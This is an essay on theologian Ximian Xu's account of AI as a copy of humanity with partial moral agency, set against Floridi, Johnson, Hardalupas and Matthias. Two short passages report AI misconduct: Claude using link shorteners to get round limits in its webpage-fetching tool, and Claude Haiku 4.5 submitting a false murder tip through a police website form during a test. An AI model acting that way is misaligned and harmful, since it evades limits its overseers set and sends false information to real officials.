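# Ximian Xu on artificial moral agency and AI personhood

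## Xu's career and the theology he brings to AI

Ximian (Simeon) Xu is a Christian theologian at the University of Cambridge who writes about the moral standing of artificial intelligence. He works in the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that descends from John Calvin and other reformers. His central claim is that AI is a copy of humanity, somewhat as Christian teaching holds that humans are a copy of God.

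In *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency*, Xu (2023) argues against putting machines and humans in the same moral category, but also against dismissing artificial moral agency altogether. He holds that AI has partial moral agency, meaning that it meets only some of the conditions that full human agency meets. In his view, AI extends the agency of the people who make and use it, and those people stay responsible for what it does.

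### From engineering to theology

Xu comes from Wenzhou in eastern China. According to *Dr Simeon Xu*, a profile by Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities (IASH), he took an engineering degree at Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics in 2011 and a master's degree in international trade and commerce law at Macquarie University, Australia, in 2013. He then went to the University of Edinburgh to study theology. In a 2024 interview, *The Theology and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, he recalls studying computer science for four years while reading theological books on the side. He also says that programming doesn't produce humanity and that people shouldn't turn themselves into machines. A version of that worry recurs in his academic work, where he objects to the idea that one could model morality like a physical system.

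Xu wrote his doctorate (2020) on the Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, whose idea of theology as the science of God he used to argue for theology's place in modern universities. He turned to AI with a research fellowship in theology and AI ethics, held jointly at Edinburgh's School of Divinity and the Edinburgh Futures Institute from September 2021 to August 2023. He then held the Duncan Forrester Fellowship from January to October 2024. Forrester thought of justice as a quality of relationships between people, and in his fellowship project Xu asked how obligation and care might enter the relationship between those who run AI surveillance and those they watch.

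Xu moved to Cambridge in January 2025. His University of Cambridge profile lists him as a Senior Research Associate in the Faculty of Divinity and co-director, with David Fergusson, of the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology. The Centre's website gives his newer title, Assistant Research Professor.

### His writings on AI

Xu's first piece on the subject for a wide readership was a 2022 article in the magazine *Christianity Today* on why AI can preach and sing but cannot worship God. The main works since then are these:

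- *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) makes the case for partial moral agency and applies it to robots in pastoral care.
- *Reconsidering Interaction Between AI and Religion* (2023), a winning entry in a Stanford essay competition, urges religious communities and AI designers to work together.
- *The Digitalised Image of God* (2024, with a 2025 copyright date) is his book-length account of AI as an "image of humanity", with chapters on consciousness, worship, moral agency and companionship.
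- *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (2024) concludes that an AI system that advises people on moral choices is not as virtuous as a human, though it may carry virtues that humans delegate to it.
- *Growth or Decline* (2025) is more doubtful about such advisors, because moral growth depends on a hope and patience that come from God's grace.
- *The Digitalized Image of God and Corrupted Human Nature* (2025) is a short article on how AI reflects human vices as well as virtues.
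- *The Imago Dei* (2026) is a general study of the image of God, with empathic AI as one of its two case studies.

(A warning for anyone who goes to the originals: in the 2023 article "AMA" is short for artificial moral agent or agency, and from 2024 Xu uses the same letters for artificial moral advisor.)

He also wrote the chapter on eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Theology*.

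Xu is working on two larger projects. One is a book provisionally titled *A Moral Theology of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets Christian virtue ethics beside Confucian moral philosophy and is meant to contribute to an international ethics of AI. The other is the *T&T Clark Handbook of Artificial Intelligence, Religion, and Ethics*, which Xu is editing with the computer scientist George Coghill. In July 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *Current Research Projects* still listed the handbook, with five planned parts running from definitions of AI to public issues. A month later *Dr. Ximian Simeon Xu*, a profile by the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR), listed the handbook as under contract and the other book as in progress. The profile is somewhat out of date, since it still listed *The Imago Dei* as "under contract" half a year after publication.

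### What a moral agent is

Xu's 2023 article starts from the definition of moral agents in Vinit Haksar's 1998 entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Haksar defines them as agents "expected to meet the demands of morality". Stones, plants and cars do not act in the relevant sense. Young children and animals do, so they may be agents, but a moral agent must also be able to conform to at least some of morality's demands.

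Xu finds three features in this passage:

1. *Expectation.* Whoever expects an agent to behave morally already takes it to have the potential to do so. To some extent, then, people presuppose an agent's moral status before they ask about it.
2. *Responsibility.* Moral demands make agents answerable for their own actions. The content of the demands differs between communities and over time, but in every case the demands hold agents responsible.
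3. *Capability.* The agent can act so as to meet moral demands, though not necessarily all of them. Moral agents sometimes fail.

The first feature is ambiguous because "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". Haksar's phrase reads more naturally as a requirement, while Xu's explanation is closer to a prediction because it depends on what the person expecting knows about the agent. The difference matters for machines because an engineer can predict that a well-tested system will behave acceptably without thinking that it has any obligations. Xu calls the encyclopedia's description of a moral agent vague, and thinks the vagueness helps explain why writers apply the term so freely to animals and computers.

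A second difficulty bears directly on Xu's own position. The definition requires only conformity to *some* moral demands, and human beings don't manage more than that either. So an AI system that really did conform to some demands and failed at others would count as a moral agent, and nothing in the definition would make its agency only "partial". Xu's grounds for that word come from ontology, the study of what things are. His working principle is that ethics rests on ontology, so one should say what sort of thing a machine is before asking who is to blame when it does harm.

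### Archetype and ectype

For that purpose Xu borrows two terms from early Protestant theology. An archetype is an original pattern, and an ectype is a copy or reflection of it. They are related roughly as a signet ring is to its mark in wax. The mark has the ring's design, and someone who had never seen the ring could learn the design from the mark, but the mark is not a second ring.

According to Xu, the first Protestant to draw the distinction was Franciscus Junius (1545–1602), who had studied in Geneva. Junius called God's knowledge of himself archetypal theology, and the knowledge of himself that God reveals to creatures ectypal theology. "Theology" here means knowledge of God, whoever has it. Archetypal theology is uncreated, infinite and complete, and God cannot pass it on. Ectypal theology is created and finite, and creatures have it only because God communicates it. Junius described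 it as "a true and definite image" of archetypal theology, so a believer's knowledge of God is limited but still true. It also differs in kind from God's own knowledge, because the whole distinction rests on Creator and creature being different kinds of being.

Lutheran and Reformed writers both adopted the distinction between archetype and ectype, mostly in their prolegomena, the opening part of a work of doctrine, where the author explains what theology is. There it remained a distinction about knowledge. Francis Turretin (1623–1687) was one of the few who applied it to human beings. The Bible teaches that God made humans in his image, and Turretin noticed that "image" can mean two things. It can mean the original that a maker copies (the archetype), in which case the image is in God and humans are made *in* it, after its pattern. Or it can mean the copy (the ectype), in which case the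 likeness is in humans and a human being *is* the image of God. Xu credits Turretin with joining the distinction to the doctrine of the image of God, but complains that he never worked out what follows for the being of humans.

Xu finds that further step in Bavinck (1854–1921). In the second volume of his *Reformed Dogmatics*, Bavinck holds that the human being *is* the image of God, rather than having or bearing it, and that this is true of the whole person, body as well as soul. He says the biblical word "image" means that God is the archetype and the human being the ectype, or copy, while "likeness" adds that the copy corresponds to the original in all its parts. Elsewhere he makes the same contrast in Latin, calling God the uncreated image (*imago increata*) and the human being the created image (*imago creata*).

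Whether humans have the image of God or are that image matters for AI. If the image were something humans possess, such as the power of reason (one of several rival readings), a machine that reasons would be an obvious candidate for possessing it too. There is no separate attribute for a machine to acquire if the image is the entire human being. Xu's emphasis on the body supports the same conclusion. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's 2023 profile *Understanding AI from a Theological Perspective*, he argues that humans and AI stay fundamentally distinct even where AI simulates human thinking, because humans have a biological nature and AI has a silicon one.

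If the copy corresponds to the original "in all parts", as Bavinck's formula says, and the copy includes a body, it is hard to see what in God the body corresponds to, since Christians do not ordinarily think that God has one. Xu's article does not address this problem. It relies on another of Bavinck's views, that the image of God refers primarily to the spiritual and moral quality of human nature but also includes the physical side.

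### A gulf and a likeness

The pair appeals to Xu because it implies both a gulf and a likeness. A copy depends on its original and isn't its equal, but it must resemble the original to be a copy.

Xu develops the moral half of this through Bavinck's contrast between being and becoming. God does not change, for better or worse, whereas becoming is part of being a creature. So human beings are already God's image, but they must also keep becoming moral to reflect God's attributes. On this account, moral life is part of what a human being is, rather than a duty added later. This move from ontology to ethics is probably the step in Xu's argument that assumes the most, since it makes being a copy morally significant from the start.

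Xu sees the same likeness and difference in creativity. Because God creates, humans, as God's ectype, also create, but they make things out of what already exists, whereas God creates out of nothing. Xu borrows the theologian Philip Hefner's description of the human being as a "created co-creator". Gregory Peterson and others have objected that the phrase blurs the distinction between God and humans. Xu answers that Hefner expressly denies that the two are equal. This is a fair defence of Hefner, but the terms archetype and ectype distinguish God from humans more clearly than his phrase does.

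### One step further, from humans to AI

Xu then extends this relation to AI. He treats AI as the ectype of human beings, just as human beings are the ectype of God. In *The Digitalised Image of God* he calls AI the *imago hominis*, the image of humanity, to distinguish it from the *imago Dei*, the image of God. None of the three older theologians applied this relation to machines, so Xu's extension needs its own support.

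In 2023 he found the support mainly in how designers work. Anne Foerst, a theologian who has written about humanoid robots, observes that engineers who try to build something intelligent need a model of intelligence, and that the obvious choice is themselves. Xu adds a piece of history. In the 1980s researchers grew dissatisfied with purely virtual systems, partly because of failures with handling objects, sensing and moving about. They turned to robots with bodies, and the human body was the most important model. (Foerst draws a bolder conclusion than Xu does. As Xu reports in the opening pages of *The Imago Dei*, she thinks the image of God does not mark off humans from machines in kind, and that humanoid robots could join human communities.)

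The 2025 article on corrupted human nature makes a different and arguably better argument. Values get into AI through its data, algorithms and model architecture, so AI "copies and reflects the values" of its designers, providers and users. A large language model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, and would resemble the people who wrote it even if its designers never meant to model it on themselves. The argument also explains why AI reflects human faults. In Reformed teaching humans are both created good and fallen, and Xu expects to find both conditions in what they make.

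Xu limits the 2023 argument to AI with human-*like* capacities, which he distinguishes from human-*level* ones, and he sets artificial general intelligence aside as fiction. That looks dated now, but the ectype claim concerns where AI comes from, not how much it can do, so on this view an AI system that outperformed people at everything would still be an image of humanity. Excluding simpler technologies is harder. Following Hefner, Xu accepts that all technology is in some sense a mirror of human beings. A hammer reflects human purposes too, and nobody proposes that it has partial moral agency. Being a human product that reflects its makers therefore can't be sufficient for partial moral agency, and the argument must depend heavily on AI's likeness to specifically human capacities.

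Being an ectype also doesn't explain why AI's agency is only partial. Human beings are ectypes too, and Xu insists that they are full moral agents. If copies of God can have full moral agency while copies of humans cannot, the reason must be a difference between God's creating and human making. Xu tries to establish that difference with his two syllogisms on artificial agency.

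## Whether AI can be a moral agent

Philosophers had been arguing about machine agency for more than twenty years when Xu offered his syllogisms. John Sullins argued that a machine would be a full moral agent if it were autonomous, acted intentionally and understood its duties. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins called the idea a delusion, arguing that machines can never fully emulate human moral reasoning. Xu developed a position between the two by working through three earlier accounts.

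A search by title found no published reply to Xu's article. No critic is known to have raised the unattributed objections below against him in print.

### Floridi and Sanders: agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, widened the class of moral agents. They define a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause good or evil, whether or not it has free will, mental states or responsibility.

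Their method comes from computer science. Anyone who describes a system has to choose which features to observe, and Floridi and Sanders call such a set of features a *level of abstraction*. A doctor who records a man's pulse and temperature works at one level, and a bank that records his income and debts works at another. They think philosophers usually discuss moral agency at a level full of human detail. At a level with less detail, they say, an agent needs only:

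- *interactivity*, which means that it changes its state in response to a stimulus;
- *autonomy*, which means that it can also change its state without one;
- *adaptability*, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A machine that learns from data can have all of these. To judge it morally, one sets a threshold on its observable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

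Xu objects that this turns morality into information processing. Moral rules change over time and cannot be plainly read from behaviour, so a model built from observable features oversimplifies moral life. He also objects that "autonomy" does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, because a machine's autonomy is the result of design. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom he quotes, points out that people choose the learning algorithm and the training data and decide when the system is ready for release. Xu finds a similar point in Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), which argues that a program may look like a moral agent to its user but never to its designer.

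The objection about design is the better one. Xu's other claim, that Floridi and Sanders equate artificial moral agents with human ones, isn't quite fair. They explicitly separate being a source of good or evil from being responsible for it, so a machine could be a moral agent in their sense even if it could not be blamed. But they give up answerability, which Xu found in the encyclopedia definition he started from, and he could have pressed them harder on that.

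### Johnson: moral entities

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, keeps the traditional definition. For behaviour to count as action, the agent must have an internal mental state that causes its outward behaviour, and the behaviour must affect someone or something that it can help or harm. Computers plausibly meet every condition except the mental state, which has to include what Johnson calls an "intending to act". Two men with a gun within reach may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, yet only one shoots, because only he formed an intending to act. Johnson attributes that difference to their freedom.

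Computers have what Johnson calls intentionality, because their designers have set them up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs and so to change the world. That makes them "moral entities", part of the moral world without being moral agents. Xu illustrates the difference with an example from Johnson and Keith Miller. A person and an electronic lock may each open a door for someone carrying a heavy package. Both perform the same function, but the person acts voluntarily and for another person, while the lock merely operates. In work with Thomas Powers, Johnson compares computers to surrogate agents, who act on a client's behalf. Unlike a computer, a human surrogate also has interests and a point of view apart from the job.

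Johnson's argument is weakest on machines that learn. She grants that some may be non-deterministic, and says "we have no way of knowing" whether they are non-deterministic in the way humans are. That uncertainty supports a more cautious conclusion than hers, which is that computers can never be moral agents by themselves.

Xu has a different complaint. Johnson and Miller say computers are always "tethered" to humans, but Johnson doesn't explain how, and the word "surrogate" suggests that the tie consists only in usefulness. Xu wants a tie between what humans are and what machines are.

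### Hardalupas: partial agents

Xu takes the term "partial moral agency" from Hardalupas's *A Systematic Account of Machine Moral Agency* (2018). In his summary, a full moral agent meets four conditions:

1. Moral rules are a proper standard for evaluating its actions.
2. It acts according to moral rules.
3. It could follow different rules.
4. It has "moral motivators", meaning that it believes the action, or the rule it follows, to be moral.

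Machines currently meet only some of these conditions, chiefly the first three. Xu regrets that Hardalupas doesn't discuss whether future machines could meet them all, and he suspects that her conditions lead back to a morality of rules.

Xu does not discuss the framework around the conditions. Hardalupas argues that a group or system can be a moral agent, and that a machine which meets some of the conditions can be part of such a system. "Partial" can therefore mean that a machine's agency is incomplete or that the machine is a component of a larger agent. Xu relies on both meanings. He likes the term because it stresses that machines are part of human moral agency, but he explains it by what machines lack. A machine can be part of human moral agency without being an incomplete agent itself, just as a goalkeeper's gloves are part of how she saves a shot without being a partial goalkeeper.

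### The two syllogisms

Xu then gives the theological argument. One syllogism concerns the difference between God's making and human making:

1. Human moral agency is the consequence of God's creation.
2. The moral agency of artefacts is the consequence of human creative work.
3. Therefore artificial moral agency differs from human moral agency, because divine and human creative work are essentially different.

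The other concerns their likeness:

1. The human being is the ectype (the copy) of God and so imitates God's creation.
2. When God creates, he also mediates morality to the human being as his ectype.
3. Therefore, when humans create computational artefacts, they mediate morality too.

The argument from difference assumes that artefacts have moral agency, since its second premise is about where that agency comes from. Johnson would reject that assumption. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that essentially different kinds of making produce essentially different things. This isn't always true. In the Gospel of John, for example, Jesus turns water into wine at a wedding, and the steward takes it for good wine of the ordinary kind.

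Xu supports the missing premise by saying that full artificial agency would make human creation equal to God's creation out of nothing. But in the second chapter of Genesis, God forms the first man from dust. If God made a full moral agent out of existing material, then full agency doesn't require creation out of nothing. Xu could answer that God also breathed life into the man, which no engineer can do. The argument would then depend on what the maker can give, and Xu would have to show that engineers can't give whatever moral agency requires.

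Some secular philosophers also think that an agent's origin matters. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that robots could have every capacity a moral agent requires and still lack autonomy because of their history. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that designed systems generally can't be responsible, though he allows exceptions for some kinds of design and thinks machines might evolve into moral agents. These arguments are better than Xu's, but they are awkward for him to borrow because Christian teaching holds that God designed human beings. If design alone removed autonomy, humans would lack it too.

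Xu's argument from likeness needs a reason to think that humans imitate the passing on of morality, since a copy doesn't imitate its original in every respect, and Xu himself says that humans cannot create out of nothing. Even if humans do imitate it, their artefacts need not be moral agents, just as a hammer carries its makers' purposes without being one. The syllogism shows at most that artefacts carry their makers' values, which is close to Johnson's earlier claim that they are moral entities.

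### What makes the agency partial

Xu draws three conclusions from the syllogisms: AI extends human morality, its moral agency is partial, and humans always remain responsible. He thinks the first follows because AI is a copy of humanity that carries its makers' values further and also reveals something about its makers. For instance, the wish for artificial companions shows that people lack human ones.

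The second conclusion needs a reason why AI's agency is partial when humans, who are also copies, have full agency. Xu's reason is that humans cannot pass on their moral agency completely, whereas God did. But on Xu's account a copy of God is finite and God is not, so God did not give humans everything in himself either. Human agency is "full" only by a human standard, and AI's agency is partial only by comparison with it, so anyone who calls AI's agency partial has to say what AI lacks.

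Xu points to the personal nature of morality. He quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) that ethical decisions belong to particular people and are "decisions for them in a non-contingent sense", whereas the truth of a scientific claim doesn't depend on who makes it. Xu adds his own premise that artefacts are standardised and so can't deal with varying contexts or with people's different reactions over time.

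That premise does not fit the models of 2026. Millions of people may use the same model, but its answers depend on what each person tells it. *Constructing an AI Moral Agent* (2025), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, describes how machine-learning systems learn dispositions that become stable during training, before the systems are used. A stable disposition can still produce different behaviour in different situations, as a person's character does. The models also do not always operate as their makers expect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, used link-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching webpages.

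Sparrow's point doesn't need the premise. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home. An AI system might know every detail, but the decision would still be hers, because he is her father and she will live with the result. The decision wouldn't be her closest friend's either, though, and the friend is a full moral agent. Sparrow is distinguishing the person who faces a dilemma from everyone who advises her. To use this distinction to show that AI's agency is partial, Xu would have to add that an AI system never faces a decision of its own.

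### The responsibility gap

Xu offers his third conclusion as an answer to Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual ways of assigning blame. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

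This arrangement fails when machines learn. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. And since the lift learns by trial and error, it can't work without making some errors. Matthias says that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

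Xu replies that AI remains ontologically connected to the humans it copies, "such that the responsibility gap is closed". But this connection doesn't give anyone control over the AI. Matthias accepted that people had made the lift, but asked whether it is fair to blame them for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. Saying that the lift copies human intelligence doesn't answer that question.

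Xu's reply would also conflict with Reformed theology, which firmly denies that God is the author of sin. If an original is responsible for its copy's actions because of the tie between them, then God is responsible for human wrongdoing, since humans are God's copy. Xu can reasonably respond that humans, as full agents, answer for themselves while AI cannot. But then AI's incomplete agency explains why the blame stays with humans, and the tie between original and copy adds nothing to the explanation.

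The tie between AI and the humans it copies also doesn't establish which human is responsible. AI copies its designers, its users and the people whose writing it learned from, and the last group surely isn't to blame for what it does. Xu sensibly places responsibility on the humans who design and use the system, but they may be different people with different degrees of fault.

Johnson has a better answer. She imagines a program that plants malicious code in other computers and learns as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She says their ignorance is no excuse because creating or launching such a program is itself "risky behavior". On this view, people are responsible for the risks they knowingly take, even when they don't control the particular result. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might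 be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this a different matter. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines, so people often have no safer alternative.

Xu is unclear on whether AI shares responsibility for its actions. He prefers "partial moral agency" to "surrogate agency" because it stresses that artificial moral agents "can never escape moral responsibility". A few pages later, he writes that the human agent is "always" responsible. The two statements are consistent if he means that somebody is always responsible for a machine's actions. If he means that the machine itself must answer for them, the statements conflict unless human and machine share the responsibility, and he doesn't say how they would. He returned to the subject in *Shall We Blame or Commend AI?* (2025), a chapter of *The Digitalised Image of God*.

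### A false tip to the police

An incident from July 2026 shows how the four accounts differ in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in the site's records as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

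Floridi and Sanders could call the model a moral agent if they chose a level of abstraction at which it was interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Whether its action was evil would depend on the threshold they used. It would be evil under a rule against false statements to the police, but might not be under a rule that counted only harm to an investigation, since the tip led to nothing. Neither result would establish who was to blame.

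On Johnson's view, the designer, the artefact and the user act together. Anthropic both made the model and used it, so there was no dispute between maker and customer. Anthropic's staff need not have intended a false tip. Johnson would ask whether it was careless to let a model act freely on live websites, where a form might reach real officials.

The incident closely fits Matthias's description of autonomous agents. He warned that they act beyond their creator's view, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. Here almost twelve weeks passed before the police heard of it. No person chose this form or wrote this tip, and in that narrow sense there was a gap in responsibility. But Anthropic controlled the conditions of the test. It could have used copies of websites or blocked the model from submitting forms. Matthias's argument that society has no alternative to such machines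 doesn't apply to a test the company could have run differently.

Xu would hold the humans responsible, which seems right and matches how the people involved behaved. The police said technology companies must take the steps needed to stop their systems from submitting false information, and Fortune reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. But calling Haiku a copy of humanity adds nothing to the case for blaming Anthropic. Johnson's point about risk is a reason to blame the company whether or not the model resembles anyone.

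### The Vatican and the case for moral AI

According to *Constructing an AI Moral Agent*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, says that AI cannot truly be a moral agent because it lacks freedom in its decisions. This view is close to Johnson's. It also accounts for human responsibility more simply than Xu's view does, because Xu must explain how something can be a moral agent, even partially, while humans carry all the responsibility. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make a secular argument about present systems in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that current AI lacks genuine agency and autonomy, partly because it operates rigidly within pre-programmed objectives.

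The American Academy of Religion paper calls the religious version of this argument "technically flawed and ethically ineffective". It argues that AI may meet many definitions of moral agency and that people will inevitably treat it as a moral agent anyway, so holding humans properly to account requires describing accurately what AI causes. This demand is fair, but causing things does not by itself make AI a moral agent, any more than it makes a hurricane one.

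The paper's case for AI moral agency draws on the psychologist Dan McAdams, who divides the human self into three layers. An *actor* responds to the present situation according to its dispositions and knowledge. An *agent* also has motives to change the future. An *author* makes a consistent story out of its past. The paper places current AI near the level of the actor and suggests that near-future AI may acquire the motives of an agent. On this account, an AI system with a stable disposition to recognise and relieve suffering would have moral agency, even without a life story. In *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial Intelligence*, the theologian Mark Graves (2022) had already proposed that theology could describe moral AI as experiencing its natural, social and moral world through interpretations.

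Like the paper, Xu takes artificial agency seriously while distinguishing it from human agency. But in the paper, moral agency depends on capacities and motives, which engineers might one day build. Xu denies that any set of capacities could make a machine the equal of a human being, because he holds that the whole human being, including the body, is the image of God.

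## The image of God, personhood and AI as an image of humanity

In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes humans in his image, but the writers never explain what the image is. Theologians have proposed many answers, which Xu sorts into four overlapping groups in *The Imago Dei*. Each group bases the image on something different, so each has different consequences for a very capable machine.

### Four readings of the image

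The *substantive* reading places the image of God in something humans have, usually reason or the soul. AI threatens this reading more directly than the others, because a machine that reasons seems to have a claim to the image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (Dorobantu, 2022) compares this to the situation after Darwin, when theologians had to accept that the intellect, which they had long treated as what set humans apart, had evolved from the abilities of animals.

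Xu defends the substantive reading against several critics. He points out that Augustine tied reason to faith and love, which together direct a person towards God. Thomas Aquinas located the image in the mind, but thought that the upright human body, which can look up to heaven, shows a trace of it. Xu therefore rejects the charge that this reading belittles the body. He also rejects the charge that it excludes people whose reason is impaired or undeveloped, since they too can live towards God. On this version, a machine that reasoned well would still need a life directed towards God to bear the image.

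The *functional* reading defines the image of God as the task of ruling and caring for the earth on God's behalf. In J. Richard Middleton's version, which Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* summarises, humans hold a royal office as God's representatives in the world. A machine could do much of a steward's work, such as managing a forest or a fishery.

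Anne Foerst accepts that consequence. She worked with the engineers at MIT who built Cog, a humanoid robot, and came to think of the image as something creatures perform. As Dorobantu reads her, the image consists in God's mandate for stewardship rather than in anything about human nature, so a sufficiently intelligent robot could choose to perform it too. Xu takes her to mean a promise and performance that create relationships, which is closer to the relational reading. But a mandate has to be given by someone, and in Genesis God gives this one to humans. A robot would not receive it just by doing the same work well.

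The *relational* reading, which Karl Barth and Emil Brunner made influential in the twentieth century, locates the image of God in people's relationships with God and one another. Noreen Herzfeld, who is trained in both theology and computer science, thinks the history of AI supports this reading. Dorobantu summarises her 2002 book as arguing that people build AI because they want another being to relate to, to replace their lost relationship with God. She expects the attempt to fail, and Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026), in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, quote her warning that AI is "bound to be a disappointment" to anyone who wants to relate to it as one person to another.

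Herzfeld's evidence is rather weak. Loneliness may explain why people build artificial companions, but engineers also build AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Even if people built all AI out of a longing for company, this would show that relationships matter to them, and relationships could matter without being the image of God. Her reading does require more of machines than conversation, though. *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the functional and relational readings can still distinguish humans from intelligent machines, but only if they stress things like spiritual priesthood and authentic personal relationships.

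On the *eschatological* reading, the image is a destiny that humans will reach in Christ. Dorobantu favours this reading in another article from 2022, and Amo Usanos and Farrugia largely agree with him. Dorobantu can easily imagine an AI that would "outsmart humans all across the board" and still lack the human calling to fulfilment in Christ. No future invention could refute this reading, since nothing a machine does counts as evidence that God has called it. But that also means the reading can't explain why God calls humans and not machines. Xu makes the related complaint that this reading is often abstract or explains little outside Christian settings.

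Xu's general objection is that each reading captures only part of what a human being is. People are body and soul together, live in communities now, and are oriented towards a future. Since Xu also says that the four readings do not compete, a reader might ask why they couldn't be combined.

### Stories and the motive to tell them

In Xu's own reading, the image of God has two roles. It *signifies* stories of God with humans and stories of ethical action towards other people. It is also a *motivator*, something God created within human beings that disposes them to "narrate" these stories, by which he seems to mean living them as well as telling them. The whole person does this, body and soul. The stories have been unfolding since the second chapter of Genesis, and Xu thinks atheists narrate them too, in their own way. On this account, an atheist who sits up with a dying neighbour is taking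 part in such a story.

The idea of the image as a motivator may be a later addition. In the publisher's summary of *The Digitalised Image of God*, the image is only the "signifier of the beginning" of the two kinds of story. The addition matters for AI because many things, such as a ring in the story of a marriage, can have a part in a story without having any motive for it.

But a motivator inside human beings looks a lot like the kind of inner feature in which the substantive reading locates the image of God. Amo Usanos and Farrugia make a similar objection to the theologian Sara Lumbreras, who wants to base the image on embodied experience instead of reason. They argue that she has kept the old structure and changed only its content. If the same is true of Xu, one can ask whether engineers might one day build a motive to worship and to act well. He can answer that only God creates the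 motive he has in mind, but that answer depends on his claim that divine and human making are essentially different.

### AI as an image of humanity

The summary of the 2024 book emphasizes a "radical distinction" between the image of God and the *imago hominis*, Xu's name for AI. Others use the Latin phrase too. Dorobantu uses it to describe what Herzfeld wrote in 2002, and the Catholic theologian Hilary Okeke applies it to AI. Xu's contribution is to connect the phrase to the doctrine of archetype and ectype, under which AI is a copy of a copy, and to ask what part such a copy could have in the stories.

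According to the summary of the 2024 book, AI "can somehow participate" in narrating them. The introduction to *The Imago Dei* explains more clearly that AI "extends the human narration of ethical performances towards others" rather than substituting for human beings. Xu's case study is empathic AI. He asks how the image of God could guide people who want AI systems to reflect empathy, and answers that such systems should add to human empathic actions.

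Suppose a helpline volunteer uses a system that detects from a caller's messages that he is more distressed than he admits. She slows down and asks a gentler question. The empathy is hers, and the system has helped her to act on it. This fits Xu's account well. Now suppose no volunteer is on duty, and the caller talks to the system alone and feels better. Xu would presumably say that the designers are the ones acting ethically, since they wanted callers to receive comfort. But the designers have never heard of this man, so they played only a small part in comforting him.

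Pope Leo XIV discusses simulated empathy in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI and the human person. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later with the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In the passages that Amo Usanos and Farrugia quote, Leo grants that AI systems can simulate empathy but says they "do not understand what they produce" and lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which humans grow in wisdom. Like Xu, he thinks human work in some way prolongs God's. But Leo puts AI in a subordinate place because it lacks understanding, which would explain why the helpline system can't be the one showing empathy. Calling the system a copy of humanity doesn't explain this, since a copy might have understanding too.

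Amo Usanos and Farrugia raise another problem with the idea that AI extends human action. Search engines rank results, and recommendation systems select which news people see. Both affect what people want and notice before they have decided anything. Amo Usanos and Farrugia call AI a "co-producer of intentionality", meaning that it helps shape what human minds are directed at, although they deny that it has a mind itself. If they are right, AI also influences which stories people think of telling. Xu's word "extends" leaves out this influence, because it covers only how people influence the machine's work.

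Around 2023, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Xu did not expect artificial general intelligence soon, and in the 2024 book he still confined his argument to "real-life AI". His denial that AI is the image of God doesn't depend on that forecast, because it rests on where AI comes from and what it is made of. The claim that AI only extends human stories is more vulnerable to advances in AI, because it is easy to accept for a system that answers one question at a time but much harder for one that works for days on plans no person has read.

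### Worship and the body

Xu's earliest argument about AI and the body concerns worship. *AI Can Preach and Sing. So Why Can't It Worship God?* (Christianity Today, 2022) opens with Mindar, a robot priest that gives a sermon on the Heart Sutra, a Buddhist text. (Xu places its temple, Kodaiji, in Tokyo, but it is in Kyoto.) Xu accepts that a robot like Mindar could preach a beautiful Christian sermon, but he denies that it could worship as humans do.

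Xu's argument is partly scientific and partly theological. The scientific part relies on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Boden argued that a computer can model metabolism but can't metabolize, because metabolism consists of chemical cycles in a living body. If minds need life and life needs metabolism, a silicon machine cannot have human-level consciousness. Xu uses Damasio to answer the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes organisms as algorithms. Damasio says that living things use algorithms, for instance in their genes, but are not algorithms themselves.

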